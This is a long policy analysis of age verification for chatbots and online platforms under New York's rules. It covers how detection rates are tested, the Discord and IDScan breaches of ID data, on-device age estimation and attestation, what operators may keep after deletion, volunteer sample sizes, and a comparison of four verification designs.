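The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that a detection rate means nothing without a fixed list of attacks. Suppose a product catches 99.5% of printed photos but only 60% of sophisticated fake videos. If 97% of the test attacks are photos and the rest are fake videos, it scores 98.3% and passes. If 80% are photos, the same product scores 91.6% and fails. Requiring testers to weight attacks by how common they are only partly solves the problem, because nobody can count the attacks that succeed unnoticed. The monthly refusal counts required of operators don't help, because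 they cover only the attempts that operators caught.

Adults who willingly take a check for a minor, such as older siblings, are the hardest case. If software catches none of them and they make up more than 2% of the test, no product can score 98%. Certifiers therefore have a strong incentive to leave such attempts out of the test, even though they are one of the most obvious ways around a check.

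It is also unclear whether using a VPN counts as circumvention under New York's draft. Ofcom uses "circumvention" only for breaking or faking a check and calls avoiding one "bypassing", and New York's phrase "method circumvention" could support a similar distinction. Rescorla and Cooper read the draft as covering a broad range of attacks, although the attorney general's explanation referred to an ISO/IEC standard on biometric attacks. They warn that if VPNs and altered devices do count, companies may have to collect more location data or exclude more devices as these techniques spread, to keep their score above 98%.

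The institute would replace the number with a duty to take appropriate steps against the most common risks. That would avoid rewarding an easy test, but a vague duty is harder to enforce, and Australia's experience with "reasonable steps" is not encouraging. Publishing a separate detection rate for each type of attack would be more informative than either approach and would require no data about real users. A regulator could see, for example, that a product stops photos but not fake videos.

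Even if the 98% detection rate were meaningful, it would apply only to single attempts. If each fake has an independent 2% chance of getting through, a teenager who can retry without limit has a better than even chance of succeeding within 35 attempts. Australian platforms allowed unlimited scans, so limiting retries might have stopped more minors than a better detector would have.

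## What has gone wrong when age-check data was kept, and does checking on the device prevent it?

Several defenses against cheating require keeping data, such as a count of attempts or a list of passport numbers, and that data can leak. The best-known leak of age-check data happened at Discord, a messaging platform that had told users it deleted ID scans after checking them.

### The ID photos in Discord's support tickets

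Discord announced a data breach on October 3, 2025. According to its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), an intruder got in through 5CA, a customer service contractor, and wanted a ransom. The intruder may have seen photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users, as well as names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have taken more data.

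Discord said the photos came from age appeals. The update describes them as images the contractor used "to review age-related appeals". An earlier announcement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach*, said they came from users "who had appealed an age determination". A different company, Veratad, handled routine ID checks, and Discord later said that its age-check vendors had no part in the incident.

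The promise that "the scan of your ID is deleted upon verification" applied to the routine check, but appeals followed a different procedure. According to a Discord help page, users locked out after someone reported them as underage had to send the Trust & Safety team a support request with a photo of themselves holding a photo ID and a sheet of paper with their Discord username. The page is undated, but this procedure would explain how ID photos got into a ticketing system. These photos were more revealing than a passport scan because each one linked a face and a legal name to a username.

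Discord didn't explain in its update why the photos still existed or how old they were. The simplest explanation is that the ticketing system kept attachments along with everything else and nobody had extended the deletion rule to it. Biometric Update points out that no regulator had required or recommended storing the documents, and that the final report of Australia's trial had warned about over-retention a month before.

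Discord called the incident a breach of its contractor, 5CA, and "not a breach of Discord". *5CA latest to deny involvement in Discord govt ID data breach* (Hersey, 2025) reports that 5CA denied any involvement and that the UK's data protection regulator was making enquiries. But Discord revoked the contractor's access to "our ticketing system", which suggests that the photos were stored in a system Discord controlled. Jacqueline Uceta filed the class action *Uceta v. Discord, Inc* (2025) four days after the announcement, accusing Discord itself of failing to protect the data.

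EFF warns that people may need a government ID to appeal when a face scan gets their age wrong. Minors can appeal too, but many of the people whose IDs leaked were probably adults whose age an earlier check had gotten wrong.

### Licenses scanned at the door

In-person ID checks can also leave copies behind. IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, sells scanners and software to entertainment venues, car rental companies and cannabis shops. Staff scan a visitor's ID at the door, and the system stores the scan in IDScan.net's cloud, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026).

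On September 1, 2026, the security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) reported that a dark web service was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licenses. His own was among them, with infrared and ultraviolet images of both sides. The timestamp matched a day in June 2025 when he rented a car from Hertz, an IDScan customer. Nine friends and relatives whose licenses he found confirmed that they had been traveling on or near the dates shown. Another researcher's scan matched a visit to a Las Vegas cannabis dispensary, one of the businesses that scan IDs to check customers' ages.

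IDScan's account differs from the sellers' on numbers and dates. It told state authorities that the hackers had stolen at least 13 to 15 million licenses, a figure that Whittaker notes may change. IDScan.net's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the intrusion from April 4 to September 2, 2026. If those dates are right, the company still had its scan of Krebs's license at least nine months after he rented the car. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year. If so, they may have taken the scan soon after he handed over his license.

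A deletion rule removes the backlog of old scans but does little against an intruder who copies new ones as they arrive. The number of licenses on sale grew by nearly 400,000 in one day while Krebs was watching. IDScan advertises more than 21 million verifications a month, so roughly 100 million passed through its products during the five months it admits to, though not all of them through the platform that the hackers entered. Over that time, hackers could have copied millions of scans even from a company that deleted each one within an hour.

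IDScan's notice gives no retention period and says the data involved depended on what each customer "chose to collect, process, or store". Caesars Entertainment told Krebs that it had stopped using the platform in February 2025 and had never authorized IDScan to retain data from its accounts. Caesars cited IDScan's assurance that the breach did not affect its visitors.

The FBI opened an inquiry on the day of Krebs's report. Three weeks later Canada's privacy commissioner began investigating IDScan's security and whether it had notified victims adequately (Smalley, 2026, *Canadian regulator opens probe of IDScan for allegedly violating data privacy laws*). In November six members of Congress wrote to IDScan and four other ID-checking companies, including Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, to ask how they manage and protect sensitive data (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification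 companies to bolster security after September hack*). IDScan says it knows of no misuse of the stolen data. But a license scan can help a thief open a line of credit, and a photograph with an address could endanger someone hiding from a violent partner.

### Who decided how long to keep the data?

A third case concerned how long data was kept rather than a theft. In January 2026 Discord tested Persona as an age-check provider for some UK users, and Persona kept what they submitted for up to seven days (Fortune, 2026). Discord's chief technology officer later wrote in *Getting Global Age Assurance Right* that all data "was deleted after completing verification". Both statements can be true, but a user who reads the second would not expect the data to be kept for a week. Fortune also reported that some of Persona's front-end files had been exposed, which its chief executive said was not a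 vulnerability. Front-end files are the code a website sends to visitors' browsers, so this was much less serious than a leak of IDs.

The leaked Discord photos came from support tickets, and the companies that ran the main check were apparently unaffected. At IDScan, the leak came from the main product, which routinely stored scans. Leaks can therefore come from the main check as well as from appeals and logs.

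In both breaches, the business that faced the customer was not the only one with a copy of the data, and the companies had no shared rule about when to delete it. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) describes a study of more than two dozen sellers of ID-checking kiosks that found the same arrangement elsewhere. Many sellers published nothing about how they handle and retain images, and they often left those decisions to customers and installers. These cases can't show how common the problem is, because a company that deletes everything on time rarely makes the news.

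A reader commenting on Biometric Update's article suggested keeping platforms out of the process and having outside providers handle appeals as well as first checks. That would have kept the IDs out of Discord's support tickets, but a provider would have held them instead, and a provider that serves many platforms is a more attractive target for hackers.

### Estimating age on the phone

Discord stopped working with the contractor and, in February 2026, announced that any partner offering facial age estimation must run it entirely on the user's device. Persona did not meet that condition, so Discord dropped it. Other vendors are also moving to on-device checks. Incode, for example, released an on-device product in July (McConvey, 2026, *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device*).

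On-device estimation runs the age-estimating software on the phone instead of the provider's server, and the phone sends only the resulting age group. Discord offers this through the company k-ID. Its help page claims that "nothing ever leaves your device", which is not quite accurate because the result has to reach Discord. The message carrying the result also reveals a time and a network address.

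Most Discord users never see the face check, because Discord first infers their age group from account activity. The rest can choose from several methods, depending on their region and device. The table is based on Discord's current help page.

| Method | Who handles the evidence | What Discord receives |
|---|---|---|
| Video selfie | The user's device | Age group |
| ID scan with a selfie | k-ID, which deletes both once it has confirmed the age | Age |
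| Credit card | k-ID and the payment company Stripe, which keeps limited financial records | Age group, or "inconclusive" |
| Passport stored in Google Wallet | Google Wallet | Age group and issuing country |
| App store age range | Apple or Google | Age range |
| AgeKey, a reusable passkey | k-ID, once, by one of the first three methods | Age group |

On-device estimation prevents selfies from leaking from a company's servers, because the company never receives them. It would not have protected the 70,000 ID photos in the Discord breach, because users sent those after failing an age check. Suppose a million adults take an on-device face check, the software wrongly rejects 10% of them, and half of those then upload an ID. The provider receives 50,000 IDs, compared with 70,000 in the Discord breach. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in MLex (2025), argues more broadly that an authenticator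 anywhere in the chain remains a potential point of failure.

Discord now lets a user placed in the wrong age group retry with another method inside the app instead of writing to support, so fewer documents should end up in tickets. A passport in a phone wallet also lets the phone handle the fallback, though it reveals the issuing country. But a wrongly rejected adult who has no wallet, credit card or app store age range to fall back on will usually have to upload an ID, and users Discord has banned as underage still have a separate appeal.

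### How does the service know the answer is genuine?

When a provider's server estimates a user's age, the service can rely on the provider's signature. If the estimate is made on the user's own phone instead, a teenager could alter the app so that it always reports that the user is an adult, or skip the app and send that result directly. Discord's help pages don't explain how it guards against this.

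The usual defense is attestation, in which the phone's hardware and its maker vouch for the app. Apple and Google both run services of this kind. The details differ, but a typical exchange has four steps:

1. The app generates a key in the phone's secure chip, and the phone's maker certifies that the key belongs to an unaltered copy of the app on a genuine phone.
2. The service sends a random number for this check.
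3. The app estimates the user's age and signs the result together with the random number.
4. The service checks the signature and the certificate, and rejects the result if either is missing or the random number is old.

This stops forged and replayed messages, but it doesn't show what was in front of the camera, so the phone also needs liveness detection. Attackers have the detection software too, so they can copy it to a computer and run thousands of pictures through it until one passes. Discord may limit how often a user can retry a method, but it can't count attempts made on the attacker's own computer.

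Like strict device requirements for wallets, attestation excludes people who run a modified operating system. Web pages generally have no equivalent to attestation, which is a problem for a chatbot that many people use in a browser. One solution is to move the check to a phone, as Discord does with a QR code on its face scan screen.

### What can an outsider verify?

Nobody can prove from a distance that a company has deleted a file, because a copy may survive in a backup or a support ticket. Contracts, audits and software inspections each provide some evidence of deletion.

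Discord says that its age-check vendors go through a security review and accept limits on how they use and retain data. Such terms mainly benefit the companies that sign them, since Discord can sue or drop a vendor that breaks them. Users can't enforce the terms and usually can't read them, and even Discord has to trust the vendor about what data the vendor has on its servers.

An auditor can inspect a company's servers, but the audit covers only the systems the company chose to show that day. Not every country requires an audit. Iain Corby, who heads the Age Verification Providers Association, told MLex in December 2025 that Ofcom did not require independent certification, so "we don't know whether they're behaving well" with personal data. His members would benefit from a rule that kept out lower-priced newcomers, but the gap in oversight he describes is real. New York's rules do require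 annual certification.

Auditors could learn more by submitting made-up IDs with distinctive names, failing some checks on purpose and filing appeals. A week later, they could search every system for those names, including backups and the support desk. This test would need no real user's data, and it would probably have found the ID photos in Discord's support tickets.

Attestation can also work in the other direction, with the company's server proving to the phone which program it is running. Some processors can isolate a program, calculate a hash of its code and sign the result. The phone compares the hash with that of a published program before it uploads an ID. If independent experts have read the program and found that it never stores images, the user has good reason to believe the company's promise not to keep them. The guarantee depends on the processor having no exploitable flaw,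 and it covers only data that the program handles, so it would not have covered a photo that a user sent to customer support.

The promise to estimate age on the device is the easiest of these to check, because researchers can test it on their own phones without the company's permission. They can take the app apart to see what it does with the video, and measure how much data the phone sends during a check. A message of a few hundred bytes cannot contain a video, but a few kilobytes is enough for a face template, the list of numbers that recognition software uses to identify a person. A small message alone therefore doesn't prove that the phone sent only an age group. Researchers would also have to repeat the test after each update, since a new version of the app could start uploading what the old one discarded.

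## What would immediate deletion make impossible, and what can replace the data?

Even when the phone estimates age for most users, some will still upload a passport, and the company has to act on the result. New York's chatbot law requires the operator to delete "information collected" for the check immediately after the attempt, unless another law makes keeping it necessary. This clearly covers the selfie and the passport scan. An important open question is whether it also covers the word "adult" stored with the account.

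### Does the age flag have to go?

On the strict reading that LaCasse's summary suggests, the operator must erase even the age flag. On a moderate reading, the operator deletes the evidence but keeps the flag.

Under the strict reading, the operator would collect far more data because it would have to check the user again at every visit. A 22-year-old who opens the chatbot every day would record 365 face videos a year instead of one. Repeated checks would also let in more minors. The 17-year-old described earlier, whose estimated ages center on 20, has a 9% chance of passing a threshold of 22 on any one attempt. With daily checks, she would have a 94% chance of getting at least one adult session in a month.

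The wording of the law favors the moderate reading. The New York State Senate's text also forbids operators to use the collected information "for any purpose other than to make such determination". If the flag counted as collected information, the operator could not use it to unlock adult features, and the check would be pointless. The law also lets an operator offer those features once it "has used" approved methods. Under the interim rule, the operator must "rely on a determination" of the user's status, which it could hardly do if it had to erase that determination.

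Regulators elsewhere have combined prompt deletion of age-check data with keeping the result. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains proposed social media rules that would require operators to delete age-check data immediately after using it. An operator that finds a user to be a minor would still have to apply that finding on its website, in its app and everywhere else, so it would need to store the finding. New York's SAFE rules, which supply the methods for the chatbot law, likewise require records of each user's age status.

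A safer test for what an operator may keep is whether it needs the item to act on the outcome of the age check. It needs the result "adult", but not an estimated age of 23.4 or a liveness score. One argument for the moderate reading instead distinguishes the selfie an operator collects from the flag it produces. That distinction would also allow the operator to keep a face template, which its software produces and which is about as sensitive as the photo.

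The clause doesn't specify who must delete the information, so it probably applies to the age-check provider's copy as well. If so, Persona's practice of deleting OpenAI users' selfies and IDs within seven days looks too slow to comply in New York.

The chatbot law doesn't define deletion either. The draft SAFE rules defined it as permanently destroying, removing or de-identifying information. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) asked the attorney general to drop de-identification, because researchers have repeatedly re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), in *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments*, wanted the definition to include a common technique in which a company encrypts each user's record with a separate key and later destroys the key, leaving the record on the disk but unreadable. That may be the only practical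 way to delete a passport scan "immediately" from backups that are hard to rewrite.

The attorney general has apparently published no guidance on the clause, and most legal commentary concerns the SAFE rules. She could define the disputed terms or order chatbot operators to keep particular records. The deletion clause exempts data "necessary for compliance" with a regulation, so operators could keep any records such an order required.

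### Seven jobs that need something after the check

The word "necessary" also limits the reasons companies can give for keeping data. For example, the interim rule requires a method that reasonably guards against circumvention, and an operator might cite that requirement to justify keeping selfies so it can recognize people who try again. But a counter of failed attempts serves much of the same purpose with less data, which weakens the legal case that keeping the selfies is necessary.

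| Job | What deletion removes | Smallest substitute | What is still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the answer | The evidence and, on the strict reading, the flag | A flag, or a signed receipt on the user's device | The basis for the answer |
| Handling appeals | The photo that the software misjudged | A new check by another method | Proof of what went wrong |
| Spotting repeated attempts | Faces and document numbers to compare | A counter for each account | Attempts from new accounts |
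| Proving compliance | The evidence behind each result | A signed record of each check, and monthly counts | Proof that a particular result was right |
| Finding biased errors | Photos to sort by group | Tests on volunteers | Errors that occur only in real use |
| Correcting a wrong result | Evidence to re-examine | Date, method and software version | Correction without bothering the user |
| Noticing an 18th birthday | The birth date | An expiry date, or a new check on request | An automatic change on the day |

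#### Remembering the answer

An operator worried about the strict reading can have the user keep the result of the age check. After the check, the operator signs a message stating that the account belongs to an adult, sends it to the user's app and erases its own copy. At the next visit, the app sends the message back, and the operator checks its own signature and the account number. Even if this counts as collecting the data again each time, the operator can delete what it received because the user still has the original.

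A user who clears her browser or changes phones loses the receipt and needs another check. An ordinary flag is simpler, but with receipts, even the strict reading wouldn't require a daily selfie.

#### Handling appeals

A user who appeals wants the operator to treat her as an adult from now on. A reviewer can decide that from new evidence, without knowing why the software misjudged her. California's proposed rules take this approach. The operator must accept additional information from the user, evaluate all of it, decide in good faith and explain the decision in writing.

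The new evidence should come from a different method, since an adult who looks 16 will probably fail a second face scan too. Rescorla and Cooper collected figures on three methods. In Australia's trial, Yoti's face software rejected 53% of 18-year-olds. Verifymy reports that its email-based check failed to confirm 11% of men and 18% of women aged 18 to 24. About 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 have no valid photo ID. If these failures were independent, only about 1% of 18-year-olds would fail all three methods. The true figure is probably higher, because people with few official records are also more likely to lack an ID.

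After immediate deletion, a user who suspects that the software fails people who look like her can't use the video it misjudged as evidence. The operator could let her download the video and its result before deleting them, so that she can decide how long to keep the evidence. The operator must also delete whatever she sends with an appeal, because reviewing her age is another age check. Discord's leaked ID photos came from appeals of this kind.

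#### Spotting repeated attempts

A scan counter stored with the account and reset every month stops a 17-year-old from making unlimited attempts to pass a face scan. She can still open a second account, which the operator could catch only by recognizing the same face or document across accounts.

Storing a hash of the passport number instead of the number itself doesn't protect it, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer can hash them all in seconds to find the match. Mixing a secret key into the hash protects the list against a thief who doesn't have the key. If the operator destroys the key at the end of each month, nobody can match the old entries to passport numbers. The operator could still notice that one passport had opened 40 accounts in a month.

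It is doubtful that New York's law allows this. The operator would have to argue that catching a reused passport is part of determining a user's age, and that some law makes it necessary to keep hashed numbers for a month. The attorney general could remove the doubt with one sentence in the rules.

#### Proving compliance

The SAFE records contain a date, a method and a status, and a company could invent all three. A provider can make the record harder to fake by signing a short statement after each check. The statement would include a random session number, the time, the software version, the pass mark and the result. An auditor could then confirm that a check took place.

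The record should include the pass mark because a certificate means little if the operator later changes the settings. Rescorla and Cooper want certification reports to state the exact configuration the certifier tested, including the challenge age. An auditor could then compare the certified pass mark with the one in the signed records. This comparison requires no faces or names, but it can't show whether a particular user was an adult.

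#### Finding biased errors

Selfies are less useful for measuring accuracy than they seem, because the operator doesn't know its users' true ages. It can't tell which of the stored photos of accepted users show 17-year-olds. Even a million such photos would not reveal the false acceptance rate for 17-year-olds, or for a smaller group such as 17-year-old girls born in West Africa.

The operator does learn some adults' true ages. If the software estimates that a woman is 17 and her passport shows that she is 22, the operator can measure the error. EPIC argued, when discussing the SAFE rules' reporting duties, that operators could gather the figures they need before deleting the underlying data. In this case, the operator could add one to its count of wrongly rejected 22-year-olds and then erase the scan.

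The limit on use, rather than the duty to delete, prevents the operator from breaking this total down by sex, because reading the sex field in a passport to measure bias is not determining the holder's age. The SAFE rules' monthly counts don't help, because they include users whom the operator reclassified from adult to minor but not adults whom it first took for minors. California's proposed rules treat a method with known differences in error rates between groups as unreasonable unless the operator takes reasonable steps against them, such as correcting imbalances in the training data. To know whether the steps worked, the operator needs test subjects whose ages and backgrounds are on record.

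#### Correcting a wrong result

An operator sometimes learns, from a parent or from the conversation itself, that a user flagged as an adult is 15. It needs only the flag to correct the error. According to Mondaq's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe*, the draft SAFE rules gave operators ten business days to reclassify a user they knew to be a minor. If the operator doubts the report, it can ask for a new check, but it can't find out whether the first one involved a fake.

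Immediate deletion is a bigger problem when the software turns out to be faulty. Suppose a researcher discovers that a fake video fools version 4.2 of a provider's software, which a chatbot company used for three weeks. If the company approves a million adults a year, it approved about 58,000 of them in that period. If it recorded which version checked each user, it can ask only those 58,000 for a new check. Otherwise it would have to ask all million, and most of them would be handing over a second selfie for no reason. Keeping a harmless fact like the version number can therefore greatly reduce what the company collects later.

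#### Noticing an 18th birthday

If an operator deletes a user's birth date, it cannot tell when the user's "minor" flag goes out of date. The draft SAFE rules would have let operators keep users' estimated ages, with the users' consent, to predict when they would turn 18. EPIC objected that this created unnecessary risk, because the rules already required a way for users to update their status. A face estimate is also a poor basis for the prediction, since it can easily be off by two or three years.

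An exact expiry date reveals the user's birthday, because a flag reading "minor until March 14, 2029" identifies someone born on March 14, 2011. Rounding the date up to the next January 1 or July 1 hides the exact day but makes the user wait about three months longer, on average, to be treated as an adult.

For a chatbot whose default version suits minors, the simplest design is to store "adult" for users who pass an age check and nothing for everyone else. A 15-year-old, an adult who declined the check and a user whose selfie was too dark would then look the same in the database, so a thief would find no list of children. Minors would ask for a check when they turn 18. This design fails if the operator must keep a record of minors, as the SAFE rules require, or must treat a 13-year-old differently from a 16-year-old.

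### How many volunteers does a test need?

A certifier can learn little about accuracy from users' selfies, so it needs people whose ages it has confirmed. It can recruit and pay them, with a parent's consent for minors, and ask permission to keep their data.

The number of volunteers depends on how small an error rate the test has to confirm. Suppose a method wrongly accepts minors at a rate *p*, and a certifier tests *n* minors. If their results are independent, the chance that the certifier sees no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the certifier needs enough volunteers to push this chance below 5%:

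*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*

For a rate of 1%, that is 299 people. The table shows the formula's results for New York's ceilings and the number of people needed if the method makes one mistake during the test.

| True age | Highest permitted false acceptance | Volunteers needed, no errors | Volunteers needed, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
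| 14 to 15 | 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 16 | 8% | 36 | 58 |
| 17 | 15% | 19 | 30 |

A test of all five age groups would take about 3,500 volunteers if no errors occur, and 3,000 of them would be children under eight, the group software can most easily tell from adults.

Confirming that a method detects at least 98% of circumvention attempts takes 149 test attempts if it catches every one. Confirming that rate separately for ten kinds of attack, from printed photos to fake videos, takes about 1,500.

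New York's ceilings apply by age, but to confirm them for each of the twelve groups in NIST's tests, a certifier would need twelve times as many people, about 42,000. Measuring each group's rate to see which groups fare worse would take fewer. Estimating a rate near 15% to within five percentage points takes about 200 people, so twelve groups of 17-year-olds would take about 2,400. Narrowing the margin to two points raises this to nearly 15,000.

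The minimum sample sizes are also too small for good products to pass reliably. A method with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without an error. To give it an 80% chance of passing, a certifier needs about 1,900 volunteers and must allow up to 12 errors. A method with an error rate closer to the limit needs more volunteers. If it accepts 13.6% of 17-year-olds, as in the earlier example, the certifier needs roughly 3,900 of them for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 15%.

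Rescorla and Cooper found the draft rules confused on this point. The draft called for "statistically significant" results and told certifiers to use the population of New York State as a baseline. But a test's precision depends on the size of the sample, not the size of the population. A representative sample of 300 fourteen-year-olds is equally informative about a small town and a large state. Rescorla and Cooper recommended specifying a margin of error and a confidence level instead.

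Repeated photos of the same person aren't independent tests of the software, because part of its error is specific to each face. If a certifier takes ten selfies of each of 300 children, it has fewer than 3,000 independent results.

### What volunteers can't show

Volunteers in a well-lit office behave differently from a teenager in a dark bedroom who badly wants the adult version. Having volunteers use their own phones at home easily removes some of this difference. A certifier can also have 16-year-old volunteers open ordinary accounts on the live service and take the check like anyone else. The certifier records who got through, and the operator can delete everything as usual. This test would also expose a company that had lowered its pass mark after certification.

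New attacks are harder to cover because a certifier can only test the ones it knows about. Accuracy can also drift when a provider updates its software, when new phones process images differently or when the mix of users changes. To check software updates, a certifier can keep a bank of photos from consenting volunteers and run each new version on them. Even with the slowest algorithm in NIST's tests, 3,500 photos would take about 70 minutes. The provider must never see the photos, or it could tune its software to them.

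Monthly counts are a poor way to detect drift. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people who take an age check each month are minors, and the method accepts 10% of the minors and 80% of the adults. It approves 7,300 people, or 73%. If an update doubles the false acceptance rate to 20%, it approves 7,400, or 74%. Chance alone would move the share approved by more than half a point in about four months out of ten, so the operator could easily miss the change.

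Volunteers are least useful for testing age inference from conversations. A certifier would need months of real chats from hundreds of teenagers, and those willing to share their chat history may write differently from those who aren't.

### Should the law allow exceptions for evidence?

Immediate deletion leaves auditors with no evidence to recheck and makes some kinds of cheating harder to detect. A person who sells fake videos can try a new one every day, and the operator has to erase each failed attempt, even though a provider would most like to study those samples. Signed records and test visits solve much of the auditing problem, but they don't provide samples of new attacks.

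Each exception to immediate deletion has a plausible reason, but together they can justify keeping data for years. An operator could ask for 30 days to handle appeals, 90 days to investigate fraud, a year for accuracy research and several years in case of a lawsuit. Because the same selfie serves every purpose, the operator would keep it for the longest period. A service that performs a million checks a month would hold about 1,400 selfies at any time if it deleted them after an hour, 233,000 after a week and 12 million after a year. An attacker who broke in would get all of them, whatever the reason for keeping them.

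Even if services deleted every video immediately except those of suspected attacks, they would mostly be keeping videos of honest users. Suppose 1% of a million checks are attacks, and the software flags 98% of the attacks but also 2% of honest users. It would flag 9,800 attacks and 19,800 honest users, so about two-thirds of the stored videos would show honest users.

The case against exceptions for raw evidence is therefore stronger than the case for them, because substitutes cover most of what operators need. It is weaker for hashed passport numbers, because replacing them would require a new kind of credential. If passport lending turns out to be common, it would be reasonable to let operators keep the hashes for one month and require them to destroy the key.

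### Do ten-year records mean ten years of selfies?

Some accounts of New York's rules, such as Mondaq's summary of the 2025 draft, describe a duty for operators to keep age assurance data for at least ten years. A reader could easily take that data to mean selfies and, given NetChoice's warning about stored data, conclude that the state was ordering companies to build an archive that hackers would want.

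The ten-year duty applies only to test records, according to ZwillGen and Captain Compliance's *New York Finalizes SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. NetChoice mentions the duty in connection with annual accuracy tests, separately from its warning. A test file might record that a volunteer was 16 and that the software estimated 19, but that volunteer agreed to take part.

The claim has some basis, because the five-year records concern real users. According to Inside Privacy, they also include "information collected for compliance with these requirements", which, read broadly, could mean the selfie. But the same rules require prompt deletion or de-identification of age-check information, so the phrase more likely means paperwork such as notices and appeal decisions. The attorney general should say so, because companies might otherwise keep everything to be safe.

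### What an operator could keep

A cautious chatbot operator in New York would delete the video or selfie, the ID scan, any face template, the birth date, the estimated age, the liveness score and the document number as soon as the age-check attempt ends, including copies in support tickets and backups. It would have its provider do the same. The table lists what the operator could probably keep. The five-year periods follow the SAFE rules, assuming their record-keeping duties also apply to chatbots. If they don't, the operator should choose shorter periods.

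| Item | Keep for | Why it is probably lawful |
|---|---|---|
| "Adult" flag | Life of the account | The law tells operators to rely on the determination |
| Date, method, software version and pass mark | Five years | The SAFE rules require the date and method; the rest describes the software |
| Provider's signed record, with a random session number | Five years | Shows that a check took place and contains no evidence of age |
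| Count of failed attempts | One month | Guards against circumvention, as the interim rule requires |
| Appeal decision and its date, without the evidence | Five years | Records an outcome, like the flag |
| "Minor" status | Five years, or not at all | Only if the SAFE record-keeping duty applies |
| Monthly totals for each method, with very small numbers merged | Five years | Describe no individual user |
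| Test results, reports and certificates | Ten years | Come from volunteers, and the SAFE rules require them |

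## Which complete designs come closest to meeting both demands?

An operator may keep only small records after an age check, but the amount of sensitive data it handles before deleting anything depends on the whole design: who has to take a check, the order of the methods, and what happens to people who fail. Two companies could use the same certified face scanner and delete every image immediately, yet one could scan five times as many faces as the other.

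### How errors add up in a chain of checks

Most services let a user who fails one method try another. The user needs to pass only one of them, which helps wrongly rejected adults but also gives minors more chances. If two methods accept minors at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, reject adults at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, and err independently, then for people who try both:

- false acceptance = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)
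- false rejection = *r*₁ × *r*₂

Two methods that each accept 15% of 17-year-olds, the most New York's rules allow, would together accept 28%. Three would accept 39%, even though each method would still be certified.

Real errors overlap to some degree. If the same 17-year-olds got past both methods, the pair would accept only 15% of them, but if different ones did, it would accept 30%. For adults, overlap increases the number rejected. Two methods that each reject 20% of adults would together reject 20% if they failed the same people, and nobody if they always failed different people. Some methods complement each other. In figures that Rescorla and Cooper collected, Yoti's face software rejected nobody aged 22 or over, while Verifymy's email-based check failed more people aged 25 to 29 than aged 18 to 24.

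The order of the methods matters too. ChatGPT's design puts inference first, so minors whom the software doesn't flag never reach the face scan. If inference misses 10% of minors, those minors get adult accounts even if the face scan is perfect.

A method's error rate also depends on who takes the check. Suppose a scanner wrongly accepts 11% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults and 1% of younger children, and 40% of a chatbot's minors are 16 or 17. If all the minors take the check, the scanner accepts 5% of them. If only the 16- and 17-year-olds try to get the adult version, it accepts 11% of the minors who take the check.

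New York tests each method separately, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that methods that each meet the standard can still perform poorly together. The draft rules tried to ensure that "virtually all users" could complete at least one method by capping the combined rate of false acceptances and inconclusive results among minors. But that cap also ignored wrongly rejected adults. Rescorla and Cooper proposed replacing it with a "collective maximum failure rate", a limit on the share of users whom every method on offer either wrongly rejects or can't classify. They left the number blank because they found too little evidence to choose one.

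Their proposal would have limited how often the whole chain wrongly rejected people but not how often it wrongly accepted them, so the pair of methods that accepts 28% would still have complied. In the later guide, Winecoff and Cooper call for limits on both errors across the whole system. Volunteers could test whether a service meets those limits by going through the live version from start to finish.

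### One chatbot, four designs

A hypothetical chatbot has 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors. Its face check accepts 5% of minors and rejects 20% of adults. All rates in this comparison are invented for illustration.

- **Check everyone.** Every user takes a face check before getting the adult version.
- **Inference first.** Software reads everyone's conversations and flags 90% of minors and 10% of adults, who must take the face check. The rest keep the adult version.
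- **Protective defaults.** Everyone starts on the restricted version. A fifth of adults and a fifth of minors ask for the adult features and take the face check.
- **Defaults plus credentials.** The same people ask, but half of the adults among them show an anonymous credential instead of their face. One in 20 of the minors borrows an adult's credential, and the other minors take the face check.

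| | Check everyone | Inference first | Protective defaults | Defaults plus credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face images | 1,000,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 | 109,000 |
| Minors who get the adult version | 5,000 | 14,500 | 1,000 | 1,950 |
| Adults the face check rejects | 180,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 | 18,000 |
| Adults who never ask and keep the restricted version | 0 | 0 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Users whose conversations the company analyzes for age | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

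Of the 14,500 minors who get the adult version under inference first, the software never flags 10,000, and the other 4,500 pass the face check. Protective defaults lets in 13,500 fewer minors because nobody gets the adult version without passing a check. But it requires 20,000 more face images, and 18,000 more adults have to show an ID or accept the restricted version.

If the face check runs on the user's phone, the main sensitive data in all four designs is the IDs uploaded by adults it rejects. If half of those adults upload an ID, checking everyone leads to 90,000 uploads, protective defaults lead to 18,000, and the other two designs lead to 9,000 each.

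Accepting credentials reduces the number of images collected and adults rejected but lets in more minors. Of the 1,950 minors admitted, 1,000 use borrowed credentials. If the company accepted only credentials, it would collect no faces but would shut out the 90,000 adults who requested access without having one. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting users choose a more private method where one is available, instead of leading them through a fixed sequence.

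The weakest assumption is that only a fifth of users ask for the adult features. The table shows the protective-defaults design, without credentials, for other shares of users.

| Share of users who ask | Face images | Minors accepted | Adults rejected | Adults who never ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 1,000 | 36,000 | 720,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 90,000 | 450,000 |
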